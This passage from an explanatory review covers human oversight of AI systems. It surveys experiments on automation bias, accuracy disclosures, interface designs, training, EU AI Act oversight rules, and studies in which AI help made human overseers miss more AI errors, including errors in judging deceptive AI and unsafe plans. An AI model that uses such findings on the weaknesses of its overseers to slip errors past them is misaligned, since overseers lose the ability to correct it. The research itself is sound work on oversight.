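These participants were somewhat better at estimating the AI's accuracy afterwards. They were off by an average of 13.8 percentage points, compared with 18.4 for those without the information. But the average estimate was similar in both groups (68.2% and 67.0%), and both groups responded to the AI in much the same way. Overall, people left their own judgement unchanged 79% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% before they saw the AI's verdict to 66.2% after it, still well below the AI's 76.3%. Most of them would have done better to rely on the AI more, but they did not do so when given the information.

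### Which accuracy figure?

One reason may be that some of Kovach and colleagues' figures were hard to use. The AI was right about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Because it classified too many people as over 21, its "over 21" verdicts were right 73% of the time and its "under 21" verdicts 80%. Users need the second pair of figures, because they see the verdict but don't know the person's age. The first pair makes the "over 21" verdicts sound more trustworthy. Participants in both groups wrongly thought the "over 21" verdicts were more accurate. Those with the information thought the AI's "over 21" verdicts were right 71% of the time and its "under 21" verdicts 62%.

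The gap between the two kinds of figure can be much larger when the thing to detect is rare. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport alarm that goes off for 95% of bags containing a threat and stays silent for 95% of harmless ones. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, out of 10,000 bags the alarm goes off for 95 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real.

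Du and colleagues tested which accuracy figures people use best. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector warned them of people in drone photographs. They could check the photographs themselves, but couldn't see the circle while doing so. Each student used two detectors, one more reliable than the other, and was given the same kind of figure for both. The weaker detector was accurately described in one of three ways. Some students learned that it was right 74% of the time overall. Others learned that 54% of its alarms and 92% of its silences were right. The rest learned that it caught 87% of threats and stayed silent in 69% of safe cases.

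| Figures the students had | Silences left unchecked, weaker detector | Silences left unchecked, better detector | Right about threats, weaker detector | Right about threats, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.5% | 79.7% | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy of alarms and of silences | 83.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Share of threats and of safe cases it got right | 37.7% | 59.8% | 85.1% | 90.4% |

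Students who knew how often the detector was right when it stayed silent checked far fewer of its silences and were no worse at detecting threats. Students with the third kind of figure checked most and did worst on the joystick task. Knowing how often the silences were right therefore saved students effort without any clear effect on how many errors they caught. The experiment can't show whether having any figure is better than having none, because every student had one.

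Du and colleagues consider it ideal to leave 92% of silences unchecked when 92% of them are right. But by the clerk's calculation, if nothing distinguishes one silence from another, each is equally worth checking, so the students should have checked either all of them or none. Checking 8% would have made sense only if they knew which 8% were most likely to be wrong.

Du and colleagues also suggest testing counts instead of percentages, because earlier research found that people reason better with counts. Lai and Tan's participants, for instance, stopped being impressed by 50% accuracy when they read that it meant 5 out of 10.

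### Where the errors are

The insurance chatbot described earlier, which does badly on questions about a rare type of policy, shows how much it can help to know where errors are likely. Out of 10,000 answers, 158 are wrong: 98 of the 9,800 answers to ordinary questions and 60 of the 200 about the rare policy. Suppose an employee has time to check 200 answers and spots every error in the ones she checks. If she knows only that the chatbot is 98.4% accurate overall, she has to choose answers at random and will find about three errors. If she knows its accuracy on each type of question, she can check all 200 answers about the rare policy and find 60 errors.

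She would still miss the 98 errors on ordinary questions. A confidence figure for each answer could help her find some of them if the chatbot is less confident when it is wrong. Some evidence suggests that people use such signals. Du and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on alarms that indicated a more likely threat. But they also cite a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues in which showing people how likely each sonar signal was to be a target did not help them tell targets from noise. A high confidence figure could also make an error harder to catch, as it did in the 1994 experiment on automated diagnoses.

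A description of typical failures could also help. Suppose the employee learns that wrong answers about the rare policy usually quote the payment limit for an ordinary one. She then knows which line of the policy document to look at, so each check is quicker and more likely to find an error. In the clerk's formula, k goes down and q goes up, so more answers become worth checking even if her opinion of the chatbot stays the same.

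There is little evidence that such descriptions help. In Mayer's experiments, people who received the safety briefing checked more without thinking less of the system, which is encouraging. But Vicente and Matute describe a study by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI's limitations and how it might err, and still followed its wrong advice.

Perhaps a description of a system's accuracy has to be specific enough to identify the cases that need checking. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, every wrong recommendation was for a picture with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. From the description "20% wrong", participants could learn only that there were errors somewhere. If they had been told that the AI tended to fail when light cells were only slightly in the majority, they would have known exactly which ten pictures to look at closely.

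### Labels for choosing a system

Accuracy figures may be more useful to people choosing a system than to people checking one. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Some participants saw only the AIs' names, while others also saw a test score for each, either about 65% or about 90%. All the good AIs had the higher score, but so did a third of the bad ones, as if they had tested well and then failed in use.

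The scores steered people away from bad AIs but did not significantly change how often people handed over decisions. When three or six of the ten AIs were bad, people who saw the scores got about one more decision right in every ten. When nine were bad, seeing the scores brought no significant gain.

A score is of little use to a buyer unless they also know how often systems with that score turn out to be bad. With three bad AIs, seven of the eight AIs that scored 90% were good, so someone who picked one of the eight at random could expect a right answer 81% of the time. With nine bad AIs, only one of the four that scored 90% was good, and someone who picked one of the four at random could expect a right answer 34% of the time.

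Another 30 people faced nine bad AIs but saw an extra label that identified all of them. They could have handed all their decisions to an AI that was right 90% of the time, but they handed over only 57.7% of decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

None of this measures whether people catch errors, because participants who handed a decision to the AI accepted its answer without seeing it first. But choosing a better system can prevent errors that users would otherwise have to catch.

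### Does knowing a system's accuracy help people catch its errors?

The usual argument for disclosing a system's accuracy is that users who know how reliable it is will trust it the right amount and catch more of its errors. But Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, found only a weak link between how closely people's trust in an automated aid matched its reliability and how well they did with it.

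Vicente and Matute's results also suggest that knowing an AI's error rate isn't strongly linked to catching its mistakes. In their first experiment, the students who saw no accuracy figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, yet they accepted the most wrong advice. In the third, the participants who noticed that the AI made errors put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. People with the AI still got about a third of the misleading pictures wrong. Participants gave these estimates at the end, though, so some may have worked out the error rate too late to use it.

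A weak link between calibration and error detection is not surprising if people are calibrated only on average. Someone who knows that one recommendation in six is wrong still has to find out which one. Good calibration also does not always lead users to catch more errors, because a well-calibrated user will sometimes be right to defer, like the clerk with her duplicate invoices. Trust that varies from case to case, as Lee and See recommend, should be more closely linked to detection. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how likely each output is to be right, instead of asking once about the whole system.

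### What a good disclosure would contain

For the insurance chatbot, a useful disclosure might read: "We tested this version in March. It got about 1 in 100 answers wrong on ordinary policies and 30 in 100 on the rare type. Most wrong answers on the rare type quoted the payment limit for an ordinary policy, so check the limit against the policy document." The employee can learn from this how often the chatbot is wrong on the type of policy she is handling, which answers to check, and what to look for. The date and version matter because an update can change a system's reliability without users noticing.

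Some parts of this advice have better evidence than others. The advantage of giving accuracy by type of case follows mostly from arithmetic, and it depends on errors being concentrated in types that users can recognise. Du and colleagues' experiment supports giving figures for the outputs people see, but the benefit it found was saved effort, and it was a single study of 60 students. Stating the error rate instead of the accuracy takes no extra effort and may help slightly. Telling users about typical failures might well be the most valuable part, but it has the least direct evidence.

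An honest disclosure may also lead people to catch a smaller share of errors. If users expect a system to be right 90% of the time and learn that it is right 99% of the time, some of them will sensibly stop checking. Whoever writes the disclosure should therefore decide beforehand which errors are too harmful to leave to users' judgment, and ask users to check for them regardless of the system's overall accuracy.

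## Which interface designs help people catch errors?

Interfaces help people catch errors mainly when they make wrong outputs easier to recognise. Many designs instead slow people down or tell them more about the system's answer. These designs often change how readily people accept advice without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

An interface can directly change how users check a system's output, whereas a disclosure changes what they believe about the system. Few interface studies report both the detection rate and the false rejection rate, but we can often calculate them from the published figures.

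### Thinking before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes users think before they can accept advice. It should stop people from checking too little and from letting the advice bias how they judge the evidence themselves. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds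 for the suggestion to appear.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. If the same rates applied to other systems, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. People probably didn't just become more suspicious, because then they would have rejected more correct suggestions than they did.

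Forcing also made the system seem more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Buçinca said participants disliked the interventions. But when asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave it 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, not a significant difference. The dislike was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking. This group also benefited most clearly, choosing the AI's wrong ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 77% without. For everyone else, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

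Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into their judgments.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

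People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, significantly fewer than the "what if" group but not significantly fewer than people who had no questions to answer. But in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback. Accuracy may be coded backwards in that model, because it also has people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, which the raw averages don't show. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the assumption questions helped.

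### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three designs, but each design had few participants. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two similar designs separately. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. They knew the AI could be wrong but not how often.

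In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half the pairs and only on request for the rest. They requested it on 26.5% of the latter. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the verdict was on request, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and slightly better, though not significantly, on pairs it got wrong. When they asked for the verdict, they tended to follow it, presumably because they were unsure. Making it optional protected them from some wrong verdicts but left them without help when they were confident and mistaken.

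In another experiment, 86 people sometimes had to answer first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. The reported shares of each kind of decision imply these rates:

| | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors caught | 72% | 62% |
| AI's right verdicts rejected | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

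Answering before they saw the AI's verdict made people catch fewer of its errors, although cognitive forcing is meant to help them catch more. It also made them reject fewer correct verdicts. Their ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones (d') was about the same with both designs, at 2.1 and 2.0, so answering first mainly made them more willing to accept the AI's answer.

Detection may have been lower because people find it hard to ignore being contradicted. Before they saw any advice, people were right about 74% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, but they abandoned about one in six of those right answers when it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues instead attribute the lower detection to cases in which people had already made the same mistake as the AI and so never saw a warning. That may be a weaker explanation, because people would presumably make most of those mistakes with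 the AI's verdict on screen too.

### A score beside the verdict

Users could use a confidence or similarity score to decide which verdicts to doubt. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues gave 75 people a face-matching task. For half the pairs of faces, the AI's verdict came with a similarity percentage.

The scores raised overall accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. With them, people were more accurate when the AI was right but slightly less accurate on average when it was wrong. The scores made people follow the AI more, so people rejected its correct answers less often but didn't catch more of its errors.

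One reason may be that the score and the verdict came from the same comparison. The software called a pair a match if its similarity was above 60%, so every wrong "match" had a fairly high score that seemed to support it. Only a score close to 60% could have served as a warning. A score from a separate system might be more useful, because it could conflict with the verdict.

Offering the scores only on request did not solve the problem. In the later paper, 77 people asked for a score on 20% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 12% of its right ones, so their doubts had some basis. But seeing the score did not significantly improve their answers when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, they did worse on pairs for which they had asked for a score. Kokje and colleagues therefore call the scores detrimental, but people asked for them when they already doubted the verdict, and that doubt may have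 caused the mistakes.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations are meant to help users see when a system has reasoned badly. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this in three experiments with 791 students, reported in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. The students acted as recruiters and judged whether 16 applicants met a list of criteria. Most students saw advice that supposedly came from screening software and was right 75% of the time.

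Some students also saw explanations. In two experiments, a heatmap coloured the words in each CV that had supposedly influenced the software most. In the third, bars showed how fully the applicant met each criterion.

Across the experiments, students caught 61–63% of the wrong advice and rejected 22–23% of the right advice. Students without advice judged 71–73% of applicants correctly, so students did worse with wrong advice than with none. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how well students did. The heatmaps did not help even when the researchers removed the 60-second limit for reading each CV. The bars made students more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong.

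*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that explanations help only if they make checking easier. The clerk's calculation applies here too, with less effort needed for each check. In the study, people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw the AI's route drawn as a line on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

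In large mazes, the line reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate overall. It had no clear effect in small or medium mazes, where people could more easily find the exit themselves. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, because they took so much work to follow. In an exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

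Vasconcelos et al. also found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The researchers didn't tell people how accurate the AI was, to make differences in trust less likely to explain the results. They don't separately report how often people rejected correct suggestions, but the higher accuracy in large mazes suggests that people didn't simply reject more suggestions regardless of whether they were right.

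The two sets of results are consistent. Anyone can see that a line through a wall is a mistake. A heatmap shows which words influenced the software, but the recruiter still has to compare the CV with every criterion. An insurance chatbot could make mistakes easy to see by showing the relevant line of the policy next to the payment limit it quoted, so that an employee only has to compare two numbers. A paragraph about why the chatbot chose that figure would give the employee more to read and might not expose the error.

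Hiding part of an explanation may not be the best way to make people think, because a complete solution is easier to check than a partial one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with people who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution reduced it more.

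### Highlighting parts of a chatbot's answer

Chatbot answers often mix right and wrong claims, so marking the doubtful parts could save users from checking everything. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways to mark them. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

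| Uncertainty shown for | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 17% |
| The whole answer | 45% | 23% |
| Each step | 48% | 18% |
| Each word | 43% | 11% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more often overall, and the table suggests they did so whether it was right or wrong. The rates imply a sensitivity of 1.0 with highlighted words and 0.9 without uncertainty information, so the highlighting mostly raised the criterion, c. People may have assumed the unmarked words were reliable.

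When each step had a score, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They still caught as many errors, so either the scores made up for the missing checks or those checks had not helped much. They were also less confident in their own answers.

Part of the problem, as Villavicencio and colleagues point out, is that language models often assign a high probability to wrong words. The word highlighting was based on how likely the model had been to choose each word. A model can split its probability between two harmless synonyms while assigning a high probability to a false figure.

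In AI-written code, highlighting the parts a programmer is most likely to change may direct attention better than highlighting the parts the model was least likely to generate. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared the two in an experiment with 30 programmers. The first kind of highlighting led to faster work and more targeted edits, although faster work doesn't prove that the programmers caught more errors.

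Highlighting the evidence for an answer can make people more likely to believe it, which is a risk when the answer is wrong. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked chatbot answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some answers came with highlights that linked facts in the question to the places where the answer used them. The highlights made checking faster and helped students recognise right answers, but they also tended to make students believe an answer was right.

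### Training with real failures

Designers can also change what people experience in training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half the students, and the researchers made sure those students knew. It worked perfectly for the rest.

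In the main test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned about failures, 80% overlooked the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. A single failure during the work seems to have made the first group about as alert as training had made the second.

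The training protected people from only one kind of error. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. People then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

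The students who experienced failures in training became warier of one function and not of the whole aid, which suggests that such experience does not simply make people accept less of everything. They also checked more, requesting information about 19 times a minute when no alarm was showing, compared with 14 for the other group. But the researchers did not report how often students raised an alarm when nothing was wrong, so it is unclear whether the training made these false alarms more common.

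*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits the result for wrong diagnoses but seems too pessimistic about missed alarms, although the size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only about ten students. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They also found that failures strongly affected people, which suggests that even a few failures could be useful in training.

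### Planted errors

If one failure can make people more alert, an organisation could plant known errors in the work that reviewers check. It would then tell reviewers which ones they had missed and remove those errors before they did harm. The aim is to stop reviewers from assuming that errors are too rare to look for.

A face-matching interface might correct users' bias towards answering "match" by planting extra pairs that show different people, but the evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied how often the two photographs showed different men. People leaned towards answering "match" when only 5% or 10% of pairs were mismatched, but showed little bias when half were. However, the rarity of mismatches did not significantly change people's accuracy, and each low-frequency block contained only two to four mismatches.

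The objection about lower acceptance is more serious here, because planted errors make mistakes seem more common than they are. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 answers from the insurance chatbot, 16 of which are wrong. At first, she catches 30% of the errors and rejects 2% of the right answers. Planted errors then make her more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so she catches 50% and rejects 6.3%, like the wary users in the earlier example. She catches about three more real errors but rejects 42 more right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false rejection does.

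Planted errors would be more useful if they made users check more carefully. An organisation can test this because it knows which errors it planted and can measure how many of them users catch. It also needs to measure how many right answers users reject, because they could catch more errors just by rejecting more answers.

The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. Kokje and colleagues checked that people were paying attention by occasionally showing them a man and a woman with the verdict "match". In one experiment, the researchers dropped only two of 80 people for failing these checks, yet people still accepted some of the AI's subtler mistakes. Catching obvious planted errors may therefore show only that a reviewer is paying attention. Bahner's results suggest that practice with one kind of failure may not help with another, so a reviewer who learns to spot wrong payment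 limits might still miss an answer that leaves out an exclusion.

### Designs by strength of evidence

The table starts with the designs that have the best evidence of helping people catch errors and ends with one that made them catch fewer.

| Design | Evidence | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that exposes the error | Several maze experiments (Vasconcelos et al.) | More in large mazes | Not reported, but overall accuracy rose | The explanation has to make the error visible |
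| Cognitive forcing | One clear benefit (Buçinca and colleagues); later results mixed | More: people followed 48% of wrong suggestions, compared with 64% | Probably slightly more | Feels more complex; one version adds a 30-second wait |
| Training with failures | One experiment with 23 students (Bahner and colleagues) | Many more missed alarms noticed; no effect on wrong diagnoses | Not reported | About a third more checking |
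| Planted errors | Indirect | Probably more | Probably more | Reviewers' time |
| Advice on request | One experiment with 80 people (Kokje and colleagues) | No significant change | Slightly more | People miss some useful advice |
| Uncertainty for each step of an answer | One experiment (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer outside checks |
| Heatmaps and bars | Three experiments (Cecil and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Bars raised confidence when advice was wrong |
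| Similarity scores | One experiment with 75 people (Kokje and colleagues) | No significant change | Fewer | Scores can seem to confirm a wrong verdict |
| Highlighting uncertain words | One experiment (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Possibly fewer | Probably fewer | More agreement with the chatbot |
| Advice only after a disagreement | One experiment with 86 people (Kokje and colleagues) | Fewer: 62%, compared with 72% | Fewer: 4.3%, compared with 6.0% | People have to answer first every time |

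## Can human oversight work when the system is trusted?

Human oversight makes a person responsible for noticing and correcting a system's errors. It can work when the system is trusted, but in several recent tests people caught well under half of the errors. Appointing a reviewer doesn't change that. The harm from missed errors depends largely on whether the system deserves the trust.

### What EU law requires

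Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

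The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

The experiments with warnings suggest that awareness of automation bias alone often does little to help people catch errors. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a manual mentions the bias more easily than whether a recruiter resists it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

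Overseers may also lack the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's AI model. The software's provider may not be able to get enough technical detail about that model, so employers may struggle to oversee the software.

Article 14 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person catches 20% of false matches, the two together catch 36% when their misses are unrelated, but still only 20% when both miss the same convincing lookalikes.

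### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green argued that such policies can do harm by giving governments a false sense of security, because having a person involved makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it.

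Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly rejects 100 claims a month, and a caseworker reviews every rejection. If the caseworker reverses 20 of the wrong rejections, 80 people still lose money they are owed. When they complain, the office can tell them that a person looked at their case. It may also blame the caseworker, who didn't build the software or choose to use it.

One reply is that an organisation can design a review to work and test whether it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges that people may over-rely on systems and that remedies such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. But it also describes tasks on which people decided more accurately when they had to choose from a set of options the system proposed. It calls the evidence mixed and examines what makes oversight effective.

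*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for human oversight to work. Overseers must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough to judge it (epistemic access), control their own behaviour (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A caseworker who sees the software's verdict but not the claimant's file lacks epistemic access, however alert they are.

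*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds two practical conditions. Overseers' training should include cases known to be wrong, and overriding the system should not damage their careers. The second condition matters if the office judges caseworkers by how many claims they close. Careful checking then lowers a caseworker's total, which raises k in the accounts clerk's formula, so caseworkers may sensibly check less even if they think poorly of the software.

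Green partly agrees with people who want to improve oversight. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Green's objection applies most clearly to untested oversight. It also applies if an office tests its caseworkers, finds that they miss most of the wrong rejections, and keeps using the software anyway.

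### How many errors get through?

As with the clerk's invoices, a lower detection rate doesn't always mean that more errors get through. If a system produces N outputs with reliability r, and its overseer has a detection rate of D, the number of errors that get through is

N × (1 − r) × (1 − D).

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 outputs.

| | Errors made | Share caught | Errors corrected | Errors that get through |
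|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Better system, trusted more | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Original system, trusted more | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

In the second row, the overseer catches a much smaller share of the errors, but only 16 get through instead of 50. In the third, the system hasn't improved but people think better of it, perhaps because of an advertisement or a run of easy cases, and 80 errors get through. The danger is that people's opinion of the system improves faster than its reliability. If detection falls from 50% to 20%, the system has to make fewer than 63 errors per 1,000 outputs for fewer errors to get through than before.

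That calculation treats every error as equally bad. Suppose one of the 1,000 outputs would wipe a customer database, and the improvement removes only ordinary errors. The chance that people miss the disastrous output rises from 50% to 80%, even though the total number of missed errors falls by about two thirds. If that output does as much damage as 1,000 ordinary errors, the expected harm rises by nearly half. People might spot such a serious error more easily, but they would have had very little practice at catching one.

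With the better system, the overseer corrects only four errors in 1,000 outputs. If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions and the overseer wrongly reverses more than four of the 980 right ones, the results become less accurate. Even then, an organisation may have good reasons to keep the overseer, such as preventing rare disasters or giving people someone to appeal to. These jobs differ from checking every output and may need a different kind of review.

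### Help from an AI can hide its errors

AI developers also need human overseers, because they use people's judgments to train and evaluate their models. The models' outputs are getting longer and more complex, so one idea is to have an AI help the overseers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of help with 416 people recruited online.

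The 3,957 questions included whether an AI was being deceptive and whether a planned action was unsafe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. One group had no help. A second group saw up to three possible answers from an AI, each with a short reason. A third group worked through questions that an AI had split into parts, often with the answers already filled in.

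People given the possible answers were right on 20.6% of the questions that the AI got wrong when tested alone, compared with 36.7% for people without help. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, because people with help did 7.3 percentage points better on the questions the AI got right. Splitting up the questions gave a similar result. Accuracy on the questions that AI got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help, while overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.5%.

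Out of 1,000 such questions, the first AI would get about 347 wrong. People without help would get about 127 of those right, but people with the possible answers would get only about 71, a large loss for anyone relying on people to correct the AI.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They collected the data for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. They also chose questions that were difficult for AI models, so the results may not apply to easier work.

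The results also don't show that people deferred because they thought highly of the AI. The possible answers appeared in random order, and people could not see which one the AI preferred. Even so, when the AI's first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, people seldom picked the right one. In such cases, on questions about lying AIs, only 11% of those who chose a listed answer chose the right one. The AI's preferred answer may also have been the one people found most convincing.

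People also became less ready to object when they had help judging whether plans were safe, a task where objecting matters a lot. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. With help, they were more accurate on safe plans, so at least some of the change seems to come from a higher threshold for calling a plan unsafe.

People working without help often made different mistakes from the AI. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, while the AI alone was right 65.3% of the time. But the researchers' automatic methods for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than always using the better of the two. The human judgments contain useful information about the AI's errors, but nobody has found a reliable way to use it.

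### When the system knows more than its overseer

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

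This is a warning for anyone who plans to use people to oversee a system that outperforms them. But the meta-analysis compared performance on whole tasks, and an overseer who slightly lowers average performance might still prevent a rare disaster.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise that analysis and report two experiments of their own, which they also presented at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026. They wanted to know what happens when people judge a model they believe is usually right. Such people might look for reasons to agree with the model because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

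In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered without help, then questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and could then change their answers. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

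Each person had one question that the chatbot had answered wrongly in the researchers' earlier tests. People got 72 of these 192 questions right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In 40, people had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. This took skill as well as suspicion, and the researchers had given everyone tips on how to question the chatbot.

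Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. This fits the idea that seeing only one side makes errors harder to notice, though the comparison was exploratory. Reading both sides might also lead people to reject more right answers.

In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in its answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. This suggests that checking can make oversight worse, so an organisation that only records whether its overseers looked something up would learn little about how many errors they catch.

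Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Some of that success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest. Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions for certain, and an AI gets 25 of those wrong. The overseer can correct all 25. If a better AI gets only one of the 100 wrong, the same overseer can correct only one error. To catch errors on the other 900, the overseer needs a way to test answers they could not have produced themselves.

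### Confident approval of faulty code

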